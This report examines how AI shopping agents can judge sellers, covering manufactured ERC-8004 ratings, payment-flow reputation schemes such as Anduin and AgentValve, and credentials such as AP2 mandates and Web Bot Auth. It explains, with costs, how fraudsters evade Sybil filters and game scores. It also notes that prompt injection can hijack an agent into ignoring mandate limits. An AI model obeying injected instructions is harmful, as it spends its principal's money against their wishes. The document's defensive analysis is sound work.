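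TrustAgent, which sells reputation scores, also groups reviewers by first funder, but its *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured* (2026) flagged only 8.8% of the ratings in a sample of 150 agents on Base. TrustAgent attributes the gap between this and Xiong and colleagues' estimate to its choice of sample. By late July, three-quarters of the 374,082 ratings on Base were for a single agent and came from 62 addresses, so a count of all ratings mostly reflects that agent rather than typical ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because Xiong and colleagues found flagged ratings on 96% of all rated agents. The registry's tripling in size since their study may also have contributed, and TrustAgent may seldom have seen two wallets with the same funder in a sample of 498 ratings. Because the estimates differ so much, an agent shouldn't use 90.6% as its base rate for fake reviewers.

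Careful attackers can evade the rule by funding their wallets through a smart contract, buying wallets that already have a history, or paying real people for reviews. If the rule made an exception for exchanges, they could also have an exchange pay each wallet directly.

Checks on a wallet's activity are also easy to defeat. On Celo, Sentinel8004 found 1,797 wallets that had each made two transactions, one to receive money and one to rate one of three agents. It now ignores wallets with fewer than five transactions, which cut one agent's score from 98 to 35. But this filter would have missed most of the 80 wallets on Base, which had made eight transactions before their first rating, and it would exclude honest newcomers.

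### Twenty ratings from two funders

Suppose an agent is considering a translation service with twenty ratings, all good. Ten of the reviewers got their first money from address A and the other ten from address B. Suppose also that 80% of customers give a good service a good rating, 40% give a bad one a good rating, and the agent starts with even odds that the service is good. Each independent good rating then doubles those odds.

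| What the agent assumes about each funder's ten wallets | Odds that the service is good | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate customers | 1,048,576 to 1 | Over 99.999% |
| One customer with ten wallets | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Equally likely to be ten customers or one | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| Equally likely to be one customer or the seller | 1.7 to 1 | 62% |

A 50% chance that the reviewers are separate people adds only four percentage points, because ten separate customers would all rate a good service well only 11% of the time, whereas one owner can easily post ten identical ratings.

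If an owner of several wallets always posts identical ratings from them, eight good ratings and two bad ones from the same ten wallets would favour a good service by 28 to 1, compared with 2.3 to 1 for ten good ratings. But once buyers reason like this, sellers can add a few complaints to their fake reviews.

In the last row, each owner may be the seller, who would praise the service whether or not it was any good. At 62%, the agent might place a small trial order but shouldn't pay for a large one in advance.

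The agent can improve on these guesses by identifying the funders. If A is a large exchange, the shared funder is weak evidence of a single owner, and the agent can give the ten ratings more weight unless they also came within minutes of each other or share the same wording. If A is an unknown address that has funded only these ten wallets, a single owner is much more likely. The agent should also check who funded A and B, since the seller may have funded both. It should then look for payments from the reviewers to the service. Missing payments are weak evidence against a rating, because escrow payments go to a shared address first.

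Most agents in the registry have fewer than twenty ratings to discount. In ASPERN's early December count, 92% of rated agents had exactly one reviewer.

### Proposed changes to the standard

Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the people who wrote the standard. They recommend that the registry separate reserved names from working agents and give each tag a fixed scale. They also recommend that summary scores use the median or leave out extreme values, and limit how much any one reviewer or funder counts. Each rating should refer to a payment or task that the registry can verify. Changing a score should cost more when more money depends on it, for example through a deposit that a dishonest reviewer loses.

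A fixed scale and a median would prevent one absurd number from ruining a long record, but they don't help when an agent has only one rating. Limiting reviews per funder makes fake reviews more expensive, but could leave all customers of an exchange sharing one vote. Requiring verified payments would exclude reviewers who bought nothing, but sellers could still buy from themselves and lose only the fees. *Anduin* and *AgentValve* also judge agents by payments, and limit how much a buyer can lose.

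Several later proposals add to ERC-8004 without changing how people leave ratings. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* combines an agent's ratings from several blockchains and gives full weight only to agents with at least 1,024 ratings. At $0.0027 each, 1,024 fake ratings cost $2.76 in fees, so this rule, though meant to stop sellers who fake ratings, may reward them. TAP's permanent penalties for misconduct are more promising, if whoever imposes them is reliable.

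ERC-8294, a June 2026 draft on validation, would let a buyer demand checks by validators from a minimum number of independent operators, according to *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證* (林, 2026). Someone would still have to establish that the operators were independent. Two more drafts followed in October, covering group decisions and links to agents' skills, tasks and identities, according to *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (EconoTimes, 2026).

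*Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* would let reviewers leave ratings that nobody can link to their addresses. This would protect honest customers' privacy but also hide the funding trail. ACTA would instead use cryptography to stop anyone from using the same credential twice. A seller who obtained twenty credentials could still leave twenty ratings, so the protection would depend on how carefully the issuer checked applicants.

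## Anduin and AgentValve, which judge by payments and limit exposure

On the ERC-8004 registry, opening fake accounts and posting reviews from them costs almost nothing, but getting honest strangers to do business with those accounts is much harder. Two proposals from autumn 2026, *Anduin* and *AgentValve*, rely on this difference. In both, a buyer starts with parties it already has reason to trust, and trusts a stranger only as far as earlier payments connect the stranger to those parties.

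### Friendship links as a defence

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) applied the idea to social networks, where a link means that two people know and trust each other. A fraudster can link fake accounts to one another at will, but each link to an honest person requires deceiving that person. Every account traces a long route through the network, and an honest account accepts another if their routes cross. Routes from fake accounts can reach the honest part of the network only over the fraudster's few links to honest people. Routes that enter over the same link continue along the same path, which limits how many fakes an honest account will accept. With ten such links and routes of 2,000 steps, it will accept at most 20,000, however many the fraudster creates.

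The social network Tuenti, which had 11 million users in Spain, tried a related method called SybilRank, described in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012). SybilRank spreads trust from accounts known to be real, one friendship at a time, and stops before much of it reaches the fakes. About 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts deserved suspension, compared with about 5% of the accounts Tuenti inspected after user complaints.

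Both methods assume that fake accounts have few links to real people, but *Íntegro* (2015), which tested a successor to SybilRank at Tuenti, points out that attackers can befriend many real users with simple tricks. A payment is a better link than an accepted friend request, which costs nothing and is therefore weak evidence of trust.

### Why the score has to depend on who is asking

According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation function is safe from Sybils, but that some asymmetric ones are. The computer scientist Traupman explains that a function is symmetric if relabelling the accounts leaves the scores unchanged. An average star rating is symmetric because it depends on the ratings and not on which accounts gave them.

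A fraudster can copy an entire market, with a fake for every seller and customer and the same ratings between them. A symmetric function then has to give the copy of the best-rated seller the same score as the original. An asymmetric function can start from an account that the fraudster can't copy, such as the buyer's own. Two buyers may then see different scores for the same seller.

### Maximum flow between six accounts

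Suppose an agent buys data from a map service and a weather service, and is considering a translation service it has never used. Two other customers, Ana and Ben, have used it.

| | Paid to Maps | Paid to Weather | Paid to Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | $6 | $4 | Nothing |
| Ana | $9 | Nothing | $9 |
| Ben | $2 | $3 | $4 |

Each payment total is the capacity of a link. The maximum flow is the most that can pass from the agent to the translation service over all routes combined. The route through Maps and Ana carries $6, because the agent has paid Maps only $6. The route through Weather and Ben carries $3, because Ben has paid Weather only $3. Those two links are now full, and every other route needs one of them, so the maximum flow is $9.

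A cut is a set of links whose removal leaves no route from the agent to the translation service. The two full links form a cut, and their capacities add up to $9. By a standard theorem, the maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut.

Now a fraudster opens a rival translation service and 100 buyer accounts, and each account pays the rival $1,000. The public record shows 100 customers and $100,000 in sales, but the fraudster still has the money, minus transaction fees. The flow from the agent to the rival is zero, because none of the 100 accounts has paid Maps or Weather.

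If one of the fake buyers pays Maps $2, the flow rises to $2, and Maps keeps the money. Spreading the $2 over all 100 accounts gives the same result. The fraudster can make the links among its own accounts as large as it likes, but every route to the rival must cross the links between Maps and the fake buyers, which total only $2.

### Anduin's three ratings

*Anduin* comes from researchers at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used for most payments on x402, the automatic payment system that few of the ERC-8004 reviewers had used. It ranks sellers that a buyer has never paid but that other customers of its suppliers have. The paper proposes three ways to do this:

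- Plain flow is the calculation above, which gives the translation service a score of 9. It can never exceed the agent's own past spending, here $10, so many sellers reach the same maximum. In the paper's tests, 78% of buyers had ties.
- Summed flow treats each customer separately. Ana alone could carry $6 and Ben alone $4, which makes 10.
- Amplified flow first multiplies the agent's payments to each supplier by the number of that supplier's customers who have also paid the candidate. The link to Maps becomes $12, because Ana and Ben both qualify, and the link to Weather stays at $4. Ana can now carry $9 and Ben $4, so the score is 13.

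The paper proves that an attacker can't raise its score above the amount it spends at sellers it doesn't own, however many accounts it opens. To match an amplified score of 13, the fraudulent translator would have to spend at least $13 at Maps and Weather.

The proof assumes that the attacker owns none of the buyer's current suppliers. If the fraudster also owned Maps, 100 fake buyers could each pay $6 to Maps and $6 to the rival translator at no cost except fees. Plain flow would still limit the rival's score to $6, the amount the agent has paid Maps, but the formulas for summed and amplified flow would both give the rival a score of 600.

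### What manipulation costs

The Circle researchers collected data on 66 million x402 payments from 157 days between March and August 2026. The payments totaled $6.1 million, and the median was one cent. For the main test, the researchers built the rankings from 90 days of payments. In the next 30 days, 813 buyers paid an established seller for the first time, and the researchers checked whether each ranking had put that seller first among an average of 381 candidates. They also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to place its own seller near the top for all 813 buyers, who had spent $41,331 in total.

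| Ranking | Correct first choice | Cost of first place | Cost of top 10 | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 | $310 |
| Spending by customers of the buyer's suppliers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of such customers | 23.2% | $358 | $100 | $50 |
| Plain flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 | $554 |

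Raw usage looks safest if only first place matters, because overtaking the most-used seller would take 12.8 million transactions, each with a fee. But an agent that compares several offers may look at the first ten or 25, and an attacker can reach those places more cheaply under raw usage than under amplified flow. Raw usage is also poor at predicting what a particular buyer will choose. Counting shared customers predicts this slightly better than amplified flow does, but is 23 times cheaper to manipulate.

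An attacker can manipulate even amplified flow for only about $10 per buyer, because money spent at a popular supplier raises the attacker's ranking with all of that supplier's customers. The largest buyer had spent $12,612 in 90 days, and an attacker could reach first place in that buyer's ranking for $291. The attacker would profit if it then won 3% of the buyer's spending over the next 90 days and delivered nothing.

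The test also doesn't show that the ranking finds good sellers, because the researchers knew which seller each buyer paid next but not whether that seller delivered. Slightly over half of buyer-seller pairs had only one payment between them. A customer who paid once, received nothing and never returned adds as much to a seller's score as a satisfied customer who paid the same amount once.

Counting the different days on which a customer paid would help, since people seldom return to a seller that cheated them. Counting days also raised the share of correct first choices from 22.8% to 25.5%. An attacker would pay little in fees to fake a long relationship, but would have to wait.

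### AgentValve's limit on payments

A score doesn't limit how much an agent can lose. In the example, the fraudster could open ten translation services, and the same $2 spent at Maps would give each a flow of $2. An agent that trusted each service for $2 could lose $20. *MeritRank* (2022) argues that scores based on maximum flow are open to Sybil attacks. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* shows that such results depend on how one defines the attacker's gain.

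One solution is to use up a link's capacity while a purchase is open. *Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) describes such a system for sites like eBay, and *AgentValve* adapts it for AI agents. In *AgentValve*, links record trust. When a buyer rates a purchase as good, the buyer's link to the seller grows by the price. A program on a blockchain lets a payment through only if the links between buyer and seller can carry the full amount.

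Suppose the agent has bought $10 of data from Maps and rated it as good. Maps has bought $8 of computing time from a hosting firm, which a fraudster owns, and also rated it as good. The agent can now pay the hosting firm up to $8. If the fraudster opens nine more firms, the agent can still have only $8 at risk with all ten together, because every route to them crosses the $8 link from Maps to the hosting firm.

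When the agent pays the full $8, the program sends the money to the seller and reserves $8 on both links. What happens next depends on the agent's rating:

| | Agent to Maps | Maps to hosting firm | Agent to hosting firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | $10 | $8 | No link |
| Waiting for a rating | $2 available | $0 available | No link |
| Good rating | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| Neutral rating, or none by the deadline | $10 | $8 | No link |
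| Bad rating | $2 | $0 | No link |

Together, honest agents can therefore never have more at risk at one time than the total capacity of all links from honest to fraudulent accounts. But the program doesn't hold the payment as escrow would, so a bad rating doesn't bring the $8 back.

A bad rating also costs the agent $8 of its link to Maps, which never cheated it. Post and colleagues, whose system has the same rule, argue that this discourages false complaints. It also discourages true ones, because if the agent says nothing, both it and the fraudster get their full links back after the deadline.

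### Buyers who leave false bad ratings

A malicious buyer could pay through a chain of honest agents and then complain, destroying capacity on every link. It first needs its own link to an honest seller, which it can get only by buying from that seller and leaving a good rating. The complaint uses up that link too, and *AgentValve* limits the number of links in a route.

With a limit of six links, the worst attack is for a fraudster to send a payment from one of its accounts to another through five honest agents, then complain about the second account. This destroys $4 of trust between honest agents for every $1 the fraudster previously spent with an honest seller. A false complaint about an honest seller can destroy $5, but the fraudster then has to pay for two purchases.

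The true cost may be lower, because the fraudster keeps whatever it bought. The seller may also refund the first purchase, and a refund doesn't remove the link. A fraudster can also do harm without complaining, by letting each reservation expire and then making another. The paper leaves this problem open.

### Tests of the payment limit

*AgentValve* tests its system on Ethereum transfers between owners of registered agents from late January to early August 2026. It treats every transfer as a purchase that satisfied the buyer. The resulting network has 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links with a median capacity of about $12.

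Adding 10,000 fake accounts behind a link didn't raise the amount at risk. Under two simpler rules, which set the limit by the number of good ratings or by total sales, the amount grew 10,000-fold. These results confirm that the program works as proved, but they don't show how easily a fraudster could get links to honest agents.

A larger problem is that honest agents often can't pay each other. Only 1.8% of possible buyer–seller pairs had any route between them. The designers tried 100 payments between connected pairs, and 50 went through with the loosest limits on routes. Another 44 would have failed under any limits because the links were too small. If those 100 pairs were typical of connected pairs, a randomly chosen buyer could have paid a randomly chosen seller less than 1% of the time.

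The network also depended heavily on a few links. Removing the most important one disconnected 12% of the connected pairs, and removing about 1% of the links disconnected 36%. In a simulated market of 8,192 accounts with six outgoing links each, all 100 payments went through, so the method may become practical as a market grows.

Checking and recording a payment to a seller with a direct link costs between $0.04 and $0.21 on Ethereum. This cost is acceptable for a $50 purchase but far too high for the one-cent purchases typical of x402.

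Post and colleagues had a much larger record, with nearly 9 million feedback entries from eBay's British site over 90 days. They estimated that Bazaar would have flagged sales worth about £165,000, or 36% of those that ended in negative feedback. In a separate simulation, it flagged between 1.1% and 4.7% of the sales that ended well, depending on the category. Flags therefore appear to have been 9 to 34 times as common among bad sales as among good ones. But if one sale in a hundred is bad and flags are nine times as common among bad sales, only about 8% of flags are right. An agent that sees a flag should use escrow or place a smaller order rather than refuse to buy.

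### Honest newcomers

Genuine new sellers and new fakes both have no flow from anyone, so an agent can infer almost nothing from zero flow except that the seller is new or unknown to the agent's suppliers. The false-alarm rates for Bazaar don't reflect this problem, because the simulation included only users with at least five transactions.

*Anduin* doesn't rate a new seller until a customer of one of the buyer's suppliers has paid that seller. A new buyer has no suppliers, so it sees no ratings. The paper suggests that new buyers start with a list of vetted sellers. After one purchase, they can begin receiving their own ratings.

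*AgentValve* relies on a set of trusted starting accounts. A new buyer can make its first payment through one of them. A new seller can pay a nonrefundable fee, and a starting account then extends it the same amount of trust. A fraudster who pays $20, takes one $20 payment and gets a bad rating only breaks even, but an honest seller with a 20% profit margin needs $100 of sales to recover the fee. Like the entry fees Friedman and Resnick considered, the fee shuts out honest sellers with little money.

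Bazaar offers newcomers two cheaper ways to start trading. Friends who already trade on the site can vouch for a newcomer, and they lose some of their own links if the newcomer cheats. Or the newcomer can leave a deposit, which the site later returns if the newcomer hasn't cheated anyone. An honest seller loses only the use of the money until then.

A buyer's agent can spend a small part of its budget on trial orders from unknown sellers, keeping each order small enough that it can afford to lose the money. If a seller delivers and the agent pays it again, later buyers will have some evidence that the seller is genuine.

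### Sellers who turn bad

Yu and colleagues warned that Sybils can behave well at first and attack later, and that the damage may far exceed what they contributed. Some sellers in the eBay records followed this pattern. One delivered for a while, then listed many goods that never arrived and took more money for them than it had from all its honest sales. Another completed hundreds of cheap sales and cheated on two expensive ones.

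Flow-based limits make such fraud harder, but it can still be profitable. Under Bazaar's rules, a seller can steal at most the total value of its successful sales to honest buyers. A seller with a 10% profit margin earns $100 from $1,000 of honest sales, and can then steal up to $1,000. Reserving capacity prevents the seller from taking hundreds of orders before the first complaint arrives. But the seller can still use 400 good sales of $5 to earn enough trust to sell one $2,000 laptop that doesn't exist. An agent should also compare its order with the largest one the seller is known to have delivered.

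In *Anduin*, a seller that starts cheating keeps the score its honest customers gave it. Because the system records payments but not complaints, payments from the seller's victims can raise the score further. The proof of the minimum attack cost doesn't cover this case because it assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker.

*AgentValve* responds to complaints only if they arrive before the deadline. It limits the amount at risk at any one moment, not total losses over time. If a buyer doesn't notice in time that a data set is fabricated, the seller's links recover and the seller can sell the same data again. An agent should check its purchases well before the deadline. For purchases whose faults take months to appear, it should use escrow with a longer period or pay in stages.

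### When the platform keeps the record

Bazaar would run on the marketplace's computers, and a buyer would see only whether the marketplace had flagged a sale. A marketplace that earns a commission on every sale could suppress the flags. It could also invent past sales between real customers and a favoured seller, which would give that seller the links to honest parties that an outside fraudster can't fake.

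Public blockchains make this harder, because any agent can download the payments and repeat the calculation, but somebody still has to decide which transfers were purchases. *Anduin* relies partly on a list of sellers published by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and can miss purchases from sellers that aren't on it. In *AgentValve*, whoever sets up the system chooses the starting accounts and how much trust each can extend. If one of those accounts is dishonest, it can extend trust to fakes. New buyers are the most exposed to this because they have no links of their own.

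On a closed site, an agent can verify only its own payments. Under plain flow, no seller's score can exceed what the buyer has already spent, whatever the site adds to the rest of the record. An agent can apply the same limit without the site's help. If it has made $200 of satisfactory purchases there, it should have no more than $200 at risk across all its open orders with unfamiliar sellers.

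## Credentials for agents, merchants and people

Payment records can't help an agent judge a shop if the companies that supply the records have no customers who have ever paid it. A credential might help, because it lets the agent rely on somebody else's check. In 2025 and 2026, payment companies, web firms and researchers proposed several kinds of credential for trade by AI agents. Most give a shop information about the agent that wants to buy, and few give the agent any information about the shop.

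### How signatures and credentials work

A digital signature uses two linked numbers, called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. If somebody changes a price in the message from $199 to $1,990, the check fails. Without the private key, nobody can in practice produce a signature that passes.

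A signature alone shows only that the holder of a key signed a message. A credential connects that key to a fact about its holder. For example, a bank can sign a statement that the holder of a particular public key has an account there. A shop that trusts the bank checks the bank's signature and then asks the customer to sign a random number. A thief who has copied the credential can't do that without the customer's private key. But if the bank was careless when it opened the account, the credential can pass both checks and still be wrong.

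### One purchase, signature by signature

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and work on the standard is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. In early 2026, Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted implementation. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses the example of a pair of gold trainers. The principal will pay up to $200 but won't be there when the agent buys them. The purchase goes like this:

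1. The agent drafts two mandates, documents that state what it may do. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable trainers and shops. The payment mandate sets the $200 limit and names the permitted payee.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, not on a language model, shows both mandates to the principal. The principal approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs them. Both include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
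3. The agent finds the trainers for $199, and the shop signs a checkout with the item, the price and the terms.
4. The agent signs a final version of each mandate. Both contain a hash of the shop's checkout, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the order.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the principal's digital wallet. The wallet checks the signatures and the limits, then issues a payment token for this purchase.
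6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop compares them with the cart, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
7. The processor signs a receipt for the payment, and the shop signs one for the order.

| Signer | Who relies on the signature | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Wallet, shop and processor | The principal approved these limits |
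| Agent | Wallet, shop and processor | The approved agent chose this order |
| Shop | Principal and agent | Whoever holds the shop's key offered these goods at this price |
| Processor | Agent and wallet | The payment succeeded or failed |

The buyer's side has to prove much more than the shop does. AP2 has rules for what the shop, the wallet, the card network and the processor verify, but none that require the agent to check who the shop is. A shop's entry consists of an ID, a name and, optionally, a website. An impostor can create its own keys and sign its own checkout, and every later check will pass. AP2 is stricter about firms that start bank transfers for customers, requiring each firm's domain name to match a certificate under EU identity rules.

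The list of permitted shops offers some protection, depending on where the agent puts it. The shop enforces the checkout mandate, so an impostor can skip the check. The wallet enforces the payment mandate, so the agent should name the permitted payee there too. Even this fails if a fake site misled the agent before it drafted the mandates, because the principal may then approve the fake site's address.

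AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page take over an agent. It therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker and limits the damage each can do. In the example, a single purchase can't cost more than $200, and the mandates expire after an hour. An agent must not use the same mandates for a second order unless the first was rejected, but a hijacked agent might ignore that rule. Wallets may refuse the second payment but don't have to, so a principal should choose a wallet that refuses it.

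The signatures are also useful after a purchase. The Universal Commerce Protocol, or UCP (2026), can carry AP2 mandates, and when it does, the buyer's side signs a document that includes the shop's signature on the checkout. If the shop then sends the wrong trainers, it can't deny what it promised. The agent should keep these documents, although they won't help the buyer recover money from a fake shop that has disappeared.

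A signed mandate can also work against the buyer. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) promises that cardholders won't have to pay unauthorised charges, but the mandate is good evidence that the principal authorised the charge. A principal who has paid a fake shop would instead have to complain that nothing arrived.

### How a shop recognises an agent

Many automated visitors to a shop's website copy data or try out stolen passwords and card numbers, and fraud systems often misclassify a buyer's agent as one of them. A site can try to identify a visitor by the name it gives or by its IP address, but anyone can copy the name, and unrelated companies may rent addresses from the same cloud provider.

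*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes signatures instead. The August draft is part of Web Bot Auth, a standard being developed at the Internet Engineering Task Force. An agent's provider publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request and includes that address so the shop can fetch the keys and check the signature.

A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds one of those keys. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. They add that nothing stops an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another. A shop can recognise an address it has dealt with before, but it learns no more from a new address than from any other new name that costs nothing to create.

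The signature may also cover less than a shop expects, so a shop shouldn't treat it as proof of an order. It only has to cover the name of the site, not the page or the contents of the request. Unless the site rejects reused signatures, anyone who intercepts such a signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires, ideally within 24 hours.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, uses the same method. According to Visa, it builds on the standard for signed web requests and is aligned with Web Bot Auth. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes the shop's main task as checking the signature of an agent that Visa has approved. Forestell (2025), Visa's chief product and strategy officer, writes in *From bot to buyer* that the protocol lets the shop establish whether the agent is authorised, which consumer is behind it, and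 whether it can pay. Forestell says other companies' protocols generally also aim to assure merchants that they can trust the agent.

Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (2025) explains that Mastercard Agent Pay registers and verifies each agent before it can use the network, then gives it "Agentic Tokens", which stand in for the card number and make each transaction traceable. The agent can type a code into a shop's ordinary card form, so the shop needs no new software. The company that delivers the shop's web pages can check the agent's Web Bot Auth signature.

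Shops can also receive data about what the consumer wants, including the cart and any transaction limits. If a shop learns during haggling that the agent may spend $200, it has little reason to accept $150. An agent should agree on the price first and then send a limit equal to that price.

According to The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent* (2026), the three companies launched a joint "Know-Your-Agent" framework in September to help card networks and digital wallets recognise trusted agents. Each network or wallet keeps its own risk controls.

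### Linking an agent to its principal

Researchers have proposed credentials that don't depend on a card network. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) extends the standards behind "log in with" buttons. One token identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a third records what the user has authorised the agent to do. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes an identifier for each running copy of an AI system, which anyone dealing with that copy could use to look up facts such as safety certifications and past incidents.

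Either kind of credential could describe a seller's agent as well as a buyer's. If two selling agents turn out to have the same principal, the buyer knows their offers aren't independent. A dishonest principal can hide the connection by registering several companies or opening several accounts with a careless issuer. A delegation token also doesn't show that the principal has any goods to sell.

### Checks on merchants

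In Vorniceanu (2026), Chris Jones, who runs the payments consultancy PSE Consulting, argues that the industry has invested heavily in verifying agents as buyers but has almost no equivalent for sellers. When fake shops posing as the British retailer Russell & Bromley appeared in a chatbot's recommendations, nobody was clearly responsible for having checked them.

Visa's own publications support Jones. In November 2025, Visa warned that criminals could build counterfeit shops to fool shopping agents. Such a shop might pass automated security checks, offer very low prices and then steal the agent's payment details. The main remedy Visa presented was its Trusted Agent Protocol, which merchants use to verify agents.

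Jones also argues, less convincingly, that people judge a shop's domain name, reviews and brand, while an autonomous agent doesn't. In the Russell & Bromley case, shoppers followed the links themselves and still lost money. An agent can also look up a domain's age or compare addresses if its designer or principal tells it to.

Merchants also face some checks. Card payment processors have to examine a shop's website when it signs up. Amazon, eBay and Airbnb check sellers' identities and business registrations. PayPal has enrolled millions of its existing merchants for sales through AI services, in effect treating their membership as a sign of legitimacy. The fake shops in the chatbot's answers had not gone through any such platform, and they only needed to be on the web to appear there.

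Visa's Agentic Directory is the closest thing to a credential for merchants. In June 2026, Visa described it as a list of agents and merchants that the company has verified as legitimate. According to Vorniceanu, agents that use Visa's infrastructure will deal only with listed merchants. Visa also reports that merchants in one pilot used the directory to tell verified agents from other traffic. A related tool, Agent Score, measures only whether an agent can navigate a site, so an impostor's site could score well.

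A listing is much stronger evidence than the lack of one. If 90% of shops are genuine, and 60% of genuine shops but only 1% of fakes are listed, a listed shop has a 99.8% chance of being genuine. An unlisted shop still has a 78% chance, so an agent that refuses every unlisted shop will mostly refuse genuine ones. If 95% of genuine shops are listed, the chance that an unlisted shop is genuine falls to 31%. The lack of a listing then becomes useful evidence, but the genuine shops that remain unlisted lose more business.

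The agent should look up a shop's web address in the directory, rather than its name, because an impostor uses the real shop's name. It should get the address from a source the shop doesn't control, such as an old receipt or a company register. When a retailer closes or changes owner, as Russell & Bromley did in 2026, there may be no official site to compare with, and the agent should ask its principal.

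### One credential per person

Even if a shop is verified, one person may have written a hundred of its reviews. *Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) describes a credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer, perhaps a government, gives each person at most one. To enforce this limit, the issuer could require a visit in person or a document that is hard to get twice.

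When a credential holder joins a service, software combines a secret in the credential with the service's name to produce a pseudonym. The holder always has the same pseudonym at that service and a different one at every other. A cryptographic proof shows that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing whose it is. Even with the issuer's help, two services can't tell from their records that they share a customer.

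Limiting how many credentials each person can hold makes fake accounts harder to open. Without a limit, one person could collect fifty credentials and write fifty reviews, even though each credential would still prove that a human was involved. On Base, one of the blockchains with an ERC-8004 registry, the fees for one rating from each of 80 wallets total about 22 cents. If every reviewer needed a different person's credential, and people rented theirs out for $20 each, the same 80 ratings would cost $1,600.

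The limit also stops a cheat from returning to a market under a new name, as does the single pseudonym per market that Friedman and Resnick considered. But because the pseudonyms can't be linked, a seller barred from one market can start with a clean record in another.

Agents could use these credentials too. A person could lend an agent the pseudonym they use at a market, which would show that a person is responsible for the agent. All of that person's agents would share the pseudonym there, so ten agents bidding for one person would appear as one bidder.

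The agent estimated a 30% chance that one person ran both accounts of the two photographers hired to check a furniture shop, and a 3.7% risk that both photos were false. If credentials cut the chance of a shared owner to 5%, the risk of two false photos falls to about 1.5%. Credentials can't reduce that risk below 1%, because two separate people may both cheat.

### Exclusion, rental and the power of issuers

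Some genuine people can't get a credential because they have no documents or smartphone, or live in a country whose documents the issuer doesn't accept. The usual remedy is to have several issuers that use different methods. This weakens the limit on names per person, since someone who qualifies with five issuers can have five names, but that is still far fewer than the thousands of accounts one owner can open today. A market can also admit people without credentials on other terms, such as escrow or a refundable deposit.

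People may also rent out or sell their credentials, as they already do with accounts on sites that pay for online work. Issuers can make this harder by requiring owners to renew in person or by tying the credential to a fingerprint or face. Neither measure stops an owner who cooperates with the renter and shows up for every check. Renting uses up the owner's only pseudonym at the market where the renter trades, but this is no loss to an owner who never shops there.

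The power of issuers is harder to limit. An issuer can refuse people, charge too much or cancel the credentials of people it dislikes. Unlinkability keeps it from seeing where people use their credentials, and competing issuers give people an alternative. But an issuer can also secretly create credentials for people who don't exist. Privacy makes this harder to detect, because nobody can trace a suspicious account to a name. If the issuer gives outside auditors access, they could compare the number of credentials with its records of applicants.

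### Sellers who stake money on their claims

A verified person can still lie about a product. Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, tested staked claims, a remedy that doesn't depend on knowing who the seller is. Their experiment involved 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of advertised product sales. Some sellers overstated the quality of their goods, and the researchers report that staked claims limited this deception.

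In a staked claim, a seller puts up money behind a particular statement, such as "this bag is leather", and can lose it if the statement is false. If the lie adds $30 to the price and buyers expose one lie in four, a stake above $120 makes lying unprofitable on average, even if sellers who are caught keep the extra $30. An honest seller gets the stake back unless judges wrongly condemn the claim. If they do so for one honest claim in a hundred, a $120 stake costs an honest seller $1.20 per sale on average.

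Each sale needs its own stake. A single stake of $120 behind fifty bags wouldn't deter a seller who gains $1,500 by lying about all of them. An agent also needs to know who holds the money and who decides whether a bag is leather, because the seller might control both. Staking doesn't deter Sybil identities whose claims are true, so five accurate listings may still come from one owner.

### Which questions each proposal answers

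| Proposal | Whom it describes | Is the party who it claims to be? | Is it independent? | Will it perform? | Is it a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Usually the buyer's agent | Shows control of a web address | No | No | No |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Buyer's agent and principal | Yes, if Visa's checks were sound | No | Shows that it can pay | No |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Buyer's agent and principal | Yes, if Mastercard's checks were sound | No | Shows that it can pay | No |
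| AP2 mandates | Both sides | Buyer: yes, if the shop trusts the signer; shop: no | No | Buyer has approved payment; shop has only promised to deliver | No |
| Delegation tokens and agent IDs | Any agent | Yes, if the issuer's checks were sound | Only if they reveal a shared principal | No | No |
| Visa's Agentic Directory | Agents and shops | Yes, if Visa's checks were sound | No | Weak evidence | No |
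| Personhood credential | A person | No, it hides the name | Limits accounts per person, but not collusion | No | Yes, though someone else may be using it |
| Staked claim | Seller | No | No | Makes a false claim costly | No |

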